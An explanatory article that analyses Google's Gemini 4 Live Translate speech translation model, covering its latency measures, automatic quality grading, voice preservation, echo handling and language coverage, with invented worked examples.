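In Google's published system, the synthetic translation in each training pair imitates the voice in the original recording, so one pair might have a deep voice in both languages and the next a high one. After enough such pairs, the model learns to match the translated voice to the one it hears. The finer audio tokens make this possible. Lee and colleagues note that Hibiki's tokens, for example, capture both the meaning of the speech and details such as timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people speaking at the same pitch.

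Google said the 3.5 model preserves intonation, pacing and pitch, but some of these are harder to carry over than others. Pitch, or how high or low the voice is, can stay much the same in any language. Intonation is the rise and fall of the voice through a sentence, and the model can't copy it moment by moment because the word order can change. The Hindi sentence about the tower ends with the verb, so a stress on "tower" at the end of the English sentence has to move to the middle of the Hindi one. Pace is hard to match when the Hindi takes longer to say than the English. If the guide speaks quickly, the translator then has to speak faster than she does, leave something out or fall behind.

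Google hasn't explained how Gemini 4 Live Translate handles any of this. The earlier system learned from pairs with matching voices, so the new model probably did too. McNeal reports that Google claims the new model has the highest "speaker similarity."

### How a translator can end up translating itself

In a two-way conversation, echo from a phone's loudspeaker can make the app translate its own output in a loop. Suppose the app is set to English and Hindi, and it plays a question aloud in Hindi. Because it is also listening for Hindi, it may translate the question back into English and play that too. The microphone then picks up the English, and the loop can continue while neither person is speaking.

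A simultaneous translator has to listen while it speaks, so its microphone can pick up its own translation from the loudspeaker. A turn-based translator can avoid this by ignoring the microphone during playback. Voice preservation may make the echo harder for the model to recognise as its own output, because it sounds like the person who has just spoken. Headphones solve the problem by keeping the translation away from the microphone.

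The usual remedy is echo cancellation. The device has a copy of the signal it sends to the loudspeaker, so it can estimate how that signal will sound at the microphone and subtract it. The estimate is never perfect, because the sound also bounces off walls and tables, and a small loudspeaker distorts it at high volume. A model can handle the remaining echo if its training includes recordings with echo and it learns to stay silent in response to them.

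Google says Gemini 4 Live Translate is less likely to retranslate its own speech, but it hasn't said which of these methods it improved. TrustList, summarising the model card, describes the model as better at ignoring its own echo, which suggests that the model itself changed. McNeal mentions "automatic echo reduction", which could equally be a filter that cleans the audio before the model receives it. Neither reports how often the new version still translates its own speech.

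### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not published a technical account of Gemini 4 Live Translate like the one for its earlier system. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) names Gemini 3 Pro as the base of the 3.5 model. Gemini 3 Pro is also the new model's main base, but this doesn't explain how a general model was adapted to translate live speech.

Google hasn't said how the new model decides when to speak, or whether it uses a fixed lookahead. Nor has it said what speech it trained the model on, how it aligned that speech with translations, how the model represents audio, or how many parameters the model has. It is also unclear how much of the original Meet system the new model keeps. The two could share training data and little else, or the new model could use the same streaming design on a much larger scale.

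GeekRadar reports that in Google's test the new model started within two seconds but ran almost five seconds behind on the average word. A translator with a constant two-second delay would be unlikely to produce that gap. The figures fit a model that starts as soon as it safely can and waits longer in the middle of sentences, which is the flexible lookahead that Google Research said in 2025 that it wanted. This is an inference, and the average could also be higher because translations take longer to say than the original or because the word order differs. An interpreter into Hindi, for example, has to hold back the verb however quickly it works.

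## How long does the listener wait?

In Google's test, Gemini 4 Live Translate started speaking 1.37 seconds sooner than Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, but its words came 0.81 seconds later on average. Most coverage of the launch gave only the first result. For example, ケータイ Watch's Japanese report on the model's arrival in Meet, *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026), gives a wait of under two seconds in its headline. That figure is correct, but it covers only the wait for the first sound.

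### Two ways to measure the delay

Google DeepMind set out two measures in June 2026, in its model card for the 3.5 model, and GeekRadar describes the same two in its account of the new test. The first is initial latency:

initial latency = start of translated speech − start of original speech

Google finds both moments with voice activity detection, software that marks where a recording contains speech. The software counts any speech, so a translator could get a good figure by opening with "So" or "Well" before conveying any of the speaker's meaning. There is no sign that Google's model does this.

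The second measure, word-level latency, covers the whole translation. Google matches the words of the original with their counterparts in the translation and averages the delays:

word-level latency = average of (start of translated word − end of source word)

Suppose the guide on the boat says "The architect built this tower after the fire" at 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds a word. The Hindi is "vastukar ne aag ke baad yah minar banai", literally "architect [*ne*] fire after this tower built". The translator starts speaking at 3.0 seconds, while the guide is still saying "fire". The table uses invented times, in seconds from when the guide starts speaking.

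| English word | Ends at | Hindi counterpart | Starts at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| architect | 0.8 | vastukar | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| built | 1.2 | banai | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| this | 1.6 | yah | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| tower | 2.0 | minar | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| after | 2.4 | ke baad | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| fire | 3.2 | aag | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The initial latency is 3.0 − 0 = 3.0 seconds. The six delays add up to 14.6 seconds, so the word-level latency is 14.6 ÷ 6, or about 2.4 seconds. This average excludes "The" and *ne* because they have no counterparts.

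The word-level figure is smaller here because it is measured from a later point, although the translator didn't speed up after it started. "Vastukar" comes 3.0 seconds after the guide begins to speak and 2.2 seconds after she finishes the word "architect". For the same reason, subtracting one of Google's figures from the other doesn't show how far the translator falls behind after its first word.

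### Google's results

GeekRadar takes its figures from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for the new model. Google ran both models through the Gemini Live API on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, including English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English.

| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial latency | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds | 43% less |
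| Word-level latency | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds | 20% more |

The second row shows the listener's average delay behind the speaker, as GeekRadar points out, so the listener doesn't fall another 4.81 seconds behind with every word. At 150 words a minute, the new model runs about 12 words behind and the old one ran 10 words behind.

The new model also starts close behind the speaker and then falls back, while the 3.5 model kept a fairly steady distance. If a speech opens with two words such as "The architect", a translation of "architect" that starts at 1.83 seconds is about 1.0 second behind on the word-level clock. To reach its average of 4.81 seconds, the new model's delay would then have to grow by about 3.8 seconds. By the same estimate, the 3.5 model started 2.4 seconds behind, and its delay grew by only 1.6 seconds to reach its average.

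According to McNeal, Google says the new model starts "in nearly half the time across more than 70 languages". In the test it took 57 per cent of the earlier time, so "nearly half" slightly overstates the improvement. The test also covered only 12 language pairs, and the average could hide large differences between them. The wait might be much shorter than 4.81 seconds for languages with similar word order, and much longer between English and Japanese.

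McNeal also reports that Google claims the new model has the fastest start time on the "Pareto frontier" of translation quality and latency. A system is on this frontier if no other system beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The new model has a higher quality score than the 3.5 model, and it also has lower latency if latency means the wait for the first sound. But the older model has the shorter average delay per word, so someone who cares most about keeping up with the speaker could reasonably prefer it.

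### How a translation can start sooner and run further behind

Initial latency depends only on when the translation starts, while word-level latency depends on the timing of every matched word. Suppose a second translator, given the guide's sentence, says "vastukar" at 1.4 seconds, pauses, and then says each of the other words one second later than the first translator did. Its initial latency is 1.4 seconds, less than half the first translator's. But only one matched word arrives sooner, by 1.6 seconds, and five arrive a second later, so the word-level latency rises from 2.4 to 3.0 seconds.

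GeekRadar's account of the test gives no cause for the rise in Google's figures, so the explanations below are only possibilities.

The new model may wait longer for context after its opening words. At 150 words a minute, a speaker has said fewer than five words when the new model starts translating at 1.83 seconds, compared with about eight when the 3.5 model starts at 3.20 seconds. The new model can often translate an opening such as "On your left" safely, because it hardly depends on what follows, but it may then have to stop and listen. This would explain why the rest of the translation doesn't stay early. To fall further behind than the 3.5 model, though, the new model must also wait longer than the 3.5 model did at the same point in the sentence.

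It may do so because it predicts fewer words before the speaker says them. When a translator correctly predicts a word, the delay for that word is negative, which lowers the average. A model that predicts less would have a longer average delay but make fewer mistakes. The rise in the quality score fits this explanation, but the score could also have risen because the new model is better at translating.

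Latency may also have increased because the translated speech lasts longer than the original. If a translation takes 20 per cent longer to say, 20 seconds of continuous speech needs 24 seconds of translation, so the translator ends up four seconds further behind, or about two seconds on average. This affects any translator, so it can explain the increase only if the new model speaks more slowly than the old one, perhaps to sound more natural, or says more, perhaps because its translation is more complete. If the 3.5 model skipped phrases, it saved the time needed to say them, and its average latency left out the skipped words because they had no translation to time. In that case, the new model's higher latency would partly reflect an improvement.

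Differences in word order are a less direct cause, because they can force the translator to wait. Here, the normal Hindi order makes it wait until the guide says "fire". Rearranging the words of a translation hardly changes the average by itself, because some words come earlier and others later. If the first translator had used the casual Hindi order, with "after the fire" at the end, and had still started at 3.0 seconds, its word-level latency would have been 2.5 seconds instead of 2.4.

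Both models translated the same language pairs, so word order alone can't explain the difference between them. But the new model may more often wait in order to use the natural word order, which would fit the better accuracy Google reports for English and Hindi.

The longer delay seems most likely to come from the model waiting for context, including when word order requires it, because that would also explain the better translations. Measuring the silence within the translations would help test this. Long pauses after the opening words would suggest that the model was waiting for context, while almost continuous speech would suggest that the translations took longer to say.

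### What the figures mean in practice

#### Conversation

In a conversation, the listener needs to hear the end of the translation before replying. Neither of Google's figures directly measures when the translation ends. In the invented example, the guide finishes speaking at 3.2 seconds. If "banai" takes half a second to say, the first translator finishes at 5.9 seconds and the second at 6.9. The second translator starts 1.6 seconds sooner, but the listener waits a second longer to reply.

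If the last word of a question is delayed as much as the average word, the listener begins to hear its translation 4.81 seconds after the speaker finishes saying it. On a video call that translates both sides, the reply has a similar delay, so a question and its answer would take about 9.6 seconds longer than without translation, up from 8.0 seconds with the 3.5 model. This delay is still much shorter than with the older cascades, but only the start of the translation arrives within the two to three seconds that the Meet team considered comfortable.

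The new model is probably faster overall for short questions. "Where is the pier?" takes about 1.6 seconds to say, so a translation that starts at 1.83 seconds begins almost as soon as the speaker stops, while one that starts at 3.20 seconds leaves 1.6 seconds of silence. A four-word question also gives the translator little time to fall behind.

GeekRadar notes that an early start is also useful because it shows that the phone has picked up the speaker's voice. Without that sign, people tend to repeat themselves, which gives the translator a second sentence to translate. But a listener who hears the translation start promptly may also expect it to end promptly, and may start to answer before the last phrase arrives. GeekRadar advises waiting for that phrase.

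#### Lectures and tours

Someone listening to an hour-long lecture experiences the initial wait once, or perhaps again after each long pause, so saving 1.37 seconds makes almost no difference. The running delay lasts the whole hour, but it does little harm if it stays steady, because the listener hears the same lecture about five seconds late.

The delay matters more when the speaker refers to something in view. A tour boat at 10 kilometres an hour covers about 13 metres in 4.81 seconds and 11 metres in 4.00 seconds, so the Hindi-speaking passenger can usually still tell which building the guide means. In a lecture with slides, the translation of the last sentence about a chart may arrive after the lecturer has moved on to the next slide.

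The delay can also grow during a lecture if the translation takes longer to say than the original. GeekRadar doesn't give the length of the 1,500 segments. If they were short, the average delay could be much lower than the delay 20 minutes into a lecture by someone who rarely pauses.

#### Spoken instructions

The most important word in an instruction may take longer than average to arrive. In the invented example, the average delay was 2.4 seconds, but "built" took 4.2 seconds because Hindi puts the verb at the end. Similarly, the warning "Don't press the red button" becomes "lal button mat dabaiye" ("red button don't press"), so the listener hears about the button before she hears not to press it. She should wait for the end of the sentence before acting, however quickly the translation begins.

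Delay is riskier when the listener must act quickly on an instruction. A driver travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 67 metres in 4.81 seconds, 11 metres more than in 4.00 seconds. If a passenger says "turn here", the driver will probably hear the translation after passing the turning. An earlier first sound would help with an instruction this short, but the car would still travel 25 metres in 1.83 seconds.

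### Phones, networks and noisy rooms

Google ran its test through the Gemini Live API, but a person using the Translate app also relies on a phone to record the speech, send it over a mobile network or Wi-Fi, and play the result, often through Bluetooth headphones that add a short delay. An app may also hold back a little audio before playing it, so that a brief network interruption doesn't break up the voice.

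These steps add to both the initial and the word-level latency. If they took half a second in total, the first sound would come after about 2.3 seconds and the average word would be about 5.3 seconds late. A weak mobile signal could add much more, and the delay could change during a sentence. Apps can reduce the delay by discarding late audio, as Grab's app did.

Background noise could also affect the timing, since in a restaurant or station the model needs to pick out one voice from several. GeekRadar cautions that the test doesn't establish that the timing would be the same "on every phone, in every room" or in every supported language.

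No independent timings of Gemini 4 Live Translate seem to have appeared in the first three days after its release. Jennings (2026) reviewed another company's product in *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review* and found that written translations appeared almost in real time but spoken ones came after a "good seven second delay". He also reported that the earbuds needed a strong signal and that background noise could affect their speed. His seven seconds can't be compared directly with Google's figures, because the product is different and he may have started timing at a different point, but users of the Translate app face the same problems with signal and noise.

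The closest hands-on report on a Google product is Schenck (2026), *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation*, which covers the company's smart glasses. Schenck tried them at an event in New York in November. He praised their translation but wouldn't use them to hold a conversation. Google brought Gemini 4 Live Translate to its eyewear the following month, so he tested the glasses before that update.

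## How accurate and natural is the translation?

In Google's test, Gemini 4 Live Translate scored 0.64 for translation quality on a scale of 0 to 1, up from 0.54 for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Both scores come from the 1,500 speech segments that Google also used to measure delay. GeekRadar describes the grading as an automated evaluation of translation errors. That description matches AutoMQM, which Google DeepMind named in June as its quality measure for the 3.5 model.

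### Grading a translation by its errors

AutoMQM imitates a human evaluation method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A professional translator compares the original with the translation, marks every stretch of text that contains an error, and gives each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, while a major error changes the meaning or makes it hard to follow. Machine translation researchers most often assign 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a passage too garbled to count as a translation. The points add up to a penalty, so a perfect translation gets 0.

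Suppose a German guide says "Der Architekt hat diesen Turm nach dem großen Brand von 1871 abgerissen" (the architect demolished this tower after the great fire of 1871). The translator predicts the verb too early and outputs "The architect built this tower after the big fire of 1871."

| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "built" instead of "demolished" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
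| "big fire" instead of "great fire" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| **Total penalty** | | | **6** |

Nine of the eleven English words (82 per cent) are right, but the listener now believes that the architect built a tower that he demolished. Another translator might lower the penalty to 5 by accepting "big fire", or raise it to 10 by calling that a major error, because the Great Fire is the name of a historical event.

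AutoMQM uses a language model to mark translation errors. The model receives the original, the translation, instructions and usually a few examples that people have already marked. It lists the errors with their categories and severities, and an ordinary program adds up the points. Google's test produced 3,000 translations, two for each segment. Marking them all by hand would take 100 hours at two minutes each, and Google would need human translators for 12 language pairs. A language model is much faster, so engineers can repeat the grading whenever they change the translation system.

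### What a score of 0.64 means

An MQM penalty rises as a translation gets worse, but Google's score falls, so Google must convert the penalty into a score. Google DeepMind wrote in June that AutoMQM produces a "fine-grained quality score", but didn't give a formula. GeekRadar gives the scale of the December scores but not the conversion, and warns that 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of words were translated correctly.

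The result depends heavily on the formula. The table uses two simple ones, 1 − penalty/25 and 1/(penalty + 1), but Google may not use either.

| | 1 − penalty ÷ 25 | 1 ÷ (1 + penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tower sentence (penalty 6) | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Penalty that gives a score of 0.54 | 11.5 | 0.85 |
| Penalty that gives a score of 0.64 | 9.0 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.64 means almost two major errors in a typical segment under the subtraction formula, but about one minor error in every two segments under the division formula. A traveller would find the first translator nearly useless and the second excellent, so it is hard to judge the quality of the translations from the score alone.

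The change from 0.54 to 0.64 is more informative. If Google's conversion resembles the subtraction formula, the new model's penalty was about 22 per cent lower, and if it resembles the division formula, about 34 per cent lower.

The 0.10 improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If Google averaged 1,500 independent segment scores, each between 0 and 1, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be at most about 0.035. However, a large sample doesn't correct for consistent grading errors.

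### English to Hindi

Webindia123's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live, Live Translate* (2026) and GeekRadar report that Google claims better accuracy for English and Hindi, but neither gives a score for that language pair.

When translating from English into Hindi, the usual difficulty is placing a phrase that comes late in the English sentence, such as "after the fire". An MQM grader might call awkward placement a minor style error. The main risk from Hindi into English is guessing the verb wrong, which is usually a major error. GeekRadar lists English to Hindi among the tested pairs but doesn't mention Hindi to English, so a Hindi-speaking passenger on the Chicago boat may benefit more from the improvement than an English speaker on a tour in Delhi.

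An average over 12 pairs can also hide differences between them. If six pairs improved by 0.20 and six didn't improve, the average would still rise by 0.10. Scores for single pairs would be less certain. If Google divided the segments evenly, each pair had 125, and the margin of error on its improvement could be as large as 0.12. A rise of 0.10 in English to Hindi alone could then be partly or wholly due to chance.

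### How far to trust an automatic grader

Automatic graders generally compare the overall quality of two translation systems more reliably than they grade a single sentence, because many of their mistakes cancel out over hundreds of sentences. Google's comparison is between systems overall. But some mistakes don't cancel out. For example, Hindi has a polite and a familiar word for "you", and a grader that never detected the wrong one would overrate every system that confused them.

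Researchers, including some at Google, are still working on how to mark translation errors automatically. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues) describes the Google Translate team's two entries in a 2025 contest between automatic graders. MetricX-25 predicts a quality score. GemSpanEval finds the errors and predicts their severities and categories, which is closer to what AutoMQM does. The team built both on Gemma 3, a language model that Google lets anyone download, and trained them further on public data from the contest's organisers.

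AutoMQM's results depend on which language model does the grading and on the instructions that model is given. Google DeepMind tested the 3.5 translator with "internal implementations" of its measures, which outsiders can't rerun. If the grader was a Gemini model, it may have favoured wording typical of Gemini models. That would matter little when comparing two Google translators that share a base model, but it could distort a comparison with another company's translator.

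It would be a more serious problem if Google had used the same grader to train the new model or to choose between trial versions of it, because the model's scores could then have improved more than its translations. There is no evidence that this happened. Google could rule it out by having professional translators score a few hundred of the segments without knowing which model produced each translation.

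*Speech Quality Assessment on S2S-ARENA*, a table on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, shows how often various judges agreed with human ratings of systems that take in speech and answer in speech. These weren't tests of translation, so the figures are only a rough guide. One of the judges, TRACE, is an automatic method that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | Content | Voice quality | Tone and other non-verbal cues |
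|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 73.3 | 48.3 | 75.0 |
| Model that hears the audio | 58.9 | 52.5 | 37.7 |
| Model that reads a transcript | 57.0 | 55.1 | 35.4 |
| TRACE | 58.0 | 51.6 | 48.1 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The automatic judges did far better than chance on content, but they agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. Giving them the audio barely helped. All of them did much worse than people on tone, and the two simpler judges weren't far above chance.

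Oddly, the highest agreement in the voice quality column came from the model that only read a transcript, which contains no voice. Perhaps people rated a voice more highly when they liked what it said, and the model picked up on the content. People agreed with each other less than half the time, so a few listeners' opinions of a translated voice are weak evidence of its quality.

### Turning speech back into text

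AutoMQM grades text, so it needs a text version of the spoken translation. Google could have graded the text that Gemini 4 Live Translate produces alongside the audio, or run a speech recogniser on the audio, as Lee and colleagues did with Hibiki and competing systems. It isn't clear which method Google used in December.

The model's text may not match what the listener hears. If the text is "lal button mat dabaiye" ("don't press the red button") but "mat" ("don't") is inaudible in the speech, a grader who reads only the text finds no error, while the listener hears an instruction to press the button. The grader also misses mispronounced names and words lost in a break in the audio.

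A speech recogniser works from the sound, but makes its own mistakes. It may miss a clearly spoken "mat", and the grader would then penalise the translator 5 points for a correct sentence. It may also hide an error, because recognisers use context to choose between similar words and may write down the sensible word when the voice said something unintelligible.

Recognition errors should lower both models' scores, but not necessarily by the same amount. If the new model speaks more clearly than the 3.5 model, the recogniser will make fewer mistakes with it, and its quality score will be higher even if both models choose the same words. Clearer speech would still help listeners, but Google would be counting it as an improvement in translation.

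Errors in transcribing the original speech can also distort the grading. If the English transcript has "peer" where the guide said "pier", the grader will mark the correct Hindi word as a mistranslation. Having a person check the English transcripts would prevent this. Transcripts don't preserve emphasis, so a translation that loses the stress in "*This* tower survived the fire" can still get full marks.

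### Rare but serious errors

Two translators can have the same average score even if one makes many small mistakes and the other makes a few terrible ones. Suppose one makes a minor error in each of 100 sentences, while another translates 80 sentences perfectly but reverses the meaning of the other 20. If a minor error counts for 1 penalty point and a reversed meaning counts for 5, both get 100 points. Most people would prefer the first translator, especially for a medical appointment.

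The usual weighting also treats all major errors alike. Dropping "mat" from the instruction about the red button loses 5 points, and so does telling a tour group that a church is a town hall. Some versions of MQM have a "critical" grade for dangerous errors, but the common research weighting has no grade above "major". It also ignores the length of an error. Simultaneous translators are particularly likely to skip a clause when they fall behind, but leaving out a ten-word clause may lose the same 5 points as getting a single word wrong.

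Lost negations could be fairly common without showing up in Google's score. If the new model dropped a "not" in 15 of the 1,500 segments, or 1 per cent, the errors would add 75 points, or 0.05 per segment. This would lower the average score by 0.002 with the subtraction formula, which rounding to two decimal places would usually hide, and by less than 0.01 with the division formula. But an hour-long tour at 150 words a minute contains about 450 sentences of 20 words, so at the same rate the passenger would hear four or five with the opposite meaning.

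AutoMQM records the category and severity of every error it finds, so it could also be used to report the number of major errors per 100 segments and a separate count of omissions and reversed meanings. Either would be much more informative for users than the average of 0.64.

### Does it sound natural?

Google measures the sound of the translation separately. For the 3.5 model, Google DeepMind used "established speech synthesis quality metrics", which it didn't name, to detect three kinds of fault:

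- Choppy audio has breaks in it, for example in the middle of a word.
- Voice drift is a gradual change in the voice, so that the guide sounds like a different person by the end of the tour.
- Artefacts are sounds that don't belong in the speech, such as clicks or a metallic ring.

Google claims that the new model has a natural, consistent voice and the highest speaker similarity, but McNeal gives no figures for these claims. He reports them as part of Google's statement about the best combinations of translation quality and latency. Those results can't support the claims because neither quality nor latency measures how the voice sounds.

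Speaker similarity is different from naturalness. A translator could imitate the guide's voice very well and still break up in the middle of words, and a preset voice could sound perfectly natural but nothing like her. Researchers usually measure similarity with a program that turns each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, then calculates how close the lists are.

A more consistent voice would be a welcome improvement. In June, Google DeepMind warned that the 3.5 model's voice might change gender. In August, Google DeepMind left this out of its list of known limitations but kept the warning that voices could shift after long pauses. Google may have fixed the gender problem or just shortened the list. Voice drift takes time to develop, so a test of short segments would probably miss it. Detecting it would require comparing the voice at the start of a long lecture with the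 voice an hour later.

Evaluations should measure pauses separately. If the new model stops to listen after its opening words, its speech could sound more halting than the 3.5 model's, even with a better voice, and listeners might trust the translation less. One useful measure would be the share of silence in the output, which Lee and colleagues reported for Hibiki and competing systems.

### Did the longer delay improve the translation?

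The quality score rose by 0.10 while the average word-level delay grew by 0.81 seconds. Google may have accepted a longer delay to improve accuracy, since both Google Research's earlier model and the wait-k models of Ma and colleagues translated better with more delay.

Those experiments varied the delay while keeping the rest of the system much the same. Google's December test compared two different models, and the new one may have had better training data, a better method of deciding when to speak, or both. If Google had made the 3.5 model wait another 0.81 seconds and its score had risen to 0.58, waiting would explain 0.04 of the improvement and other changes the remaining 0.06. Without such a test, waiting could account for anywhere from none to all of the improvement.

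The better translation may have caused some of the delay, because a model that skips fewer clauses loses fewer points for omissions but takes longer to speak.

The two averages are consistent with a trade of speed for accuracy, but they aren't enough to show that one took place. If accuracy improved most in the language pairs where the delay grew most, the longer delay would be a more likely explanation, though 12 pairs are too few to prove it. The best experiment would be to run Gemini 4 Live Translate at several delays and grade the translations at each one.

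## Which languages does it handle, and where does it fail?

Gemini 4 Live Translate covers more than 70 languages, the same figure Google gives for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Google's developer guide for the 3.5 model lists each language it supports. The new model probably covers mostly the same ones, although Google may have added or dropped a few in December.

### The official list

The list for the 3.5 model has 78 entries but covers 76 languages, because Chinese and Portuguese each have two entries. The table gives examples from each region and some of the missing languages.

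| Region | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Basque, Catalan, Icelandic, Polish, Ukrainian | Bosnian, Irish, Maltese, Welsh |
| Africa | Amharic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Zulu | Igbo, Oromo, Somali, Yoruba |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Arabic, Hebrew, Kazakh, Persian, Turkish | Kurdish, Kyrgyz, Pashto, Tajik |
| South Asia | Bengali, Hindi, Sinhala, Tamil, Urdu | Assamese, Odia |
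| East and South-East Asia | Burmese, Japanese, Javanese, Khmer, Korean | Cantonese, Cebuano, Tibetan |
| The Americas | English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | Guarani, Haitian Creole, Quechua |

Coverage is best in Europe, where the list includes 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages. Coverage is patchier elsewhere. In Nigeria, for example, the list includes Hausa but not Yoruba or Igbo, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

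It's unclear which spoken varieties some entries in the language list cover. The two Chinese entries differ in their written characters, which a listener can't hear, and Cantonese has no entry of its own. Arabic has only one entry, although a Moroccan and an Iraqi speaking their everyday dialects may struggle to understand each other. Google doesn't specify which dialects the model handles.

### What "over 2,000 combinations" means

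Any n languages form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Seventy languages form 2,415 pairs and 76 form 2,850, so Google's figure of over 2,000 combinations for the 3.5 model is, if anything, low. It appears to be a count of the pairs a user can choose, and does not measure how well the model translates each one.

Each pair can be translated in two directions, which makes 5,700 translation tasks for 76 languages. Google's December test covered 12 of them. The three that GeekRadar names involve only English, German, Hindi and Japanese. The other nine could add at most 18 languages, so the test left out at least 54 of the 76. If all 12 tasks included English, it left out at least 63.

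Only 75 of the 2,850 pairs include English. The rest matter most in Google Meet, where the 3.5 model was supposed to let a French speaker and a Hindi speaker talk without using English. There is usually less translated material for these pairs than for pairs that include English, so developers often use English as a bridge, either in the system itself or when they make its training data. This can lose information. For example, French and Hindi each have a polite word for "you" ("vous" and "aap"), but English has only "you", so a translator that went from French to Hindi through English would have to guess how polite to be. Google hasn't disclosed whether its model uses English in this way.

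### Languages with little training data

Google publishes no quality scores for individual languages. Its list of supported languages includes Icelandic and Akan, a language of Ghana, alongside Spanish, with no indication of how well the model handles each. When the 3.5 model came out in June, the technology site Gadget Hacks pointed out that nobody had publicly tested it on languages with less training data. Google had cited a leading result on the WMT25 benchmark, but that measures written translation.

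Xu and Sainath credit the December 2025 beta's wide language coverage to Gemini's general knowledge, its command of many languages and its ability to process sound. A general model learns a lot about a language from text, so it may translate reasonably well without many recordings of human interpreters. It can also apply what it learns from one language to a related one.

Text doesn't teach a model how people pronounce the words, though, and the effects of scarce data can compound. Google made the training examples for its 2025 Meet system with a speech recogniser, a text translator and a speech synthesiser. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of these handles 95 per cent of clips well in Spanish but only 80 per cent in Akan. If their failures are independent, about 86 per cent of the Spanish examples would be good, compared with 51 per cent of the Akan ones. Filters could remove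 many of the bad examples, but that would leave even less Akan to learn from. Google may have trained the newer models differently.

For now, the average score of 0.64 is a poor guide to how well the model handles less common languages. A traveller who plans to rely on one of them would learn more by trying the app with a bilingual friend.

### Detecting the language

A developer using the 3.5 model chooses only the target language, which is English by default. The model detects the source language from the audio. It must also detect when someone is already speaking the target language. It stays silent in that case by default, but a developer can have it repeat the speech instead.

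Two copies of the translator sharing a microphone can therefore handle a two-way conversation, with one translating into Hindi and the other into English. When the boat guide speaks English, the Hindi copy translates and the English copy stays silent. When the passenger asks a question in Hindi, the copies swap roles.

Google DeepMind says the 3.5 model may misidentify the language when speakers have non-native accents, use similar languages or switch rapidly between languages. An accent is confusing because the words belong to one language but the sounds resemble another. This must come up often in international meetings, where many people speak English as a second language.

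Google's list also includes many similar languages, such as Hindi and Urdu, Croatian and Serbian, and Malay and Indonesian. Confusing them sometimes has little effect on the translation. For example, "Mera ghar yahan hai" ("my house is here") is ordinary in both Hindi and Urdu. If the model picks the wrong one, the transcript may appear in a script the user can't read, but the English translation should be the same.

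According to Google's developer guide, detection errors generally "should only impact the input transcript", and the translation should still be accurate. That is plausible for a direct model, which can translate the sound without relying on the transcript. But the guide gives no error rates, and Google DeepMind's model cards list the same weakness without saying that the translation should still be accurate.

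The model could mistranslate speech if it confuses similar languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, the guide's own example. Suppose an English speaker wearing headphones has dinner with a Brazilian and an Argentine, who are talking quickly, each in their own language. The Argentine says "La salsa está exquisita", which means "The sauce is delicious". In Portuguese, "salsa" means parsley and "esquisita" means strange, so if the model is still interpreting the conversation as Portuguese, the English speaker may hear "The parsley is strange". If Google is right, she will hear the correct translation, and only the transcript will contain Portuguese spellings.

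Detection errors could also make the model stay silent when it should translate. If the Brazilian wears the headphones and the model mistakes the Argentine's Spanish for Portuguese, it may leave the speech untranslated. Google's statement implies that this shouldn't happen, but it would be worth testing, because a listener can't tell a missed sentence from a normal pause.

Rapid switching often happens within a sentence. An office worker in Delhi might say "Meeting cancel ho gayi hai, so let's talk on Monday." The first half is Hindi with two English words, and the second half is English. With English as the target language and the default setting, the translator should say "The meeting has been cancelled" and then stop. A colleague in the same room can hear the rest directly unless the translated voice covers it, which may well happen because the translation runs several seconds late.

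### Voices that change or stick

The 3.5 model's translated voice can shift after long pauses. It can also have the wrong gender, which Google's developer guide attributes to "how the speech starts". A simultaneous translator has to choose a voice after hearing very little. Gemini 4 Live Translate starts sooner than the 3.5 model did and has even less speech to judge from, so it could get the gender wrong more often unless Google has improved how it chooses a voice.

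A wrong guess about the speaker's gender could also affect the words. In Hindi, a tired man says "main thak gaya hoon" and a tired woman says "main thak gayi hoon". English uses "I'm tired" for both, so a translator has to infer the gender from the speaker's voice or something else in the conversation.

When several people speak in quick succession, the 3.5 model may use the same voice for all of them. Imagine a buyer viewing a flat in Lisbon while the two owners discuss her offer in Portuguese. Through her headphones she hears:

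"Shall we lower the price?" "No." "She's the only buyer." "Wait until Friday."

She can tell from two voices that one owner wants to sell now and the other wants to hold out. If the translation uses the same voice for both, they sound like a single person thinking aloud, and she doesn't know whom to persuade. The translation would still get full marks on an error-based quality score like Google's, because every word is correct.

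This should be easier to avoid on a video call than with a phone on a table, which records everyone together. On a call, each participant usually has a separate microphone, so the software can keep their voices apart.

### Noise and other people's conversations

Google's launch post for the 3.5 model said apps built on it could handle "loud, unpredictable environments". But Google's documentation for cloud customers says the model filters "moderate" noise, and warns that strong background chatter or people talking over each other can make the translation ambiguous.

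Chatter is harder to filter than engine noise because it is also speech. On the boat, the model needs to translate the guide and ignore the couple discussing lunch behind the passenger. But someone at a market using continuous listening, the mode that translates everything nearby into the listener's language, may want to hear that kind of remark. The model has no direct information about which speaker the listener cares about. It can use loudness and who has been talking so far, but the couple may be much closer to the phone than the guide.

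The translator also has only one stream of output, so when two people talk at once, it must either leave one out or translate them one after the other and fall further behind. A human interpreter has the same problem, but can ask people to speak one at a time.

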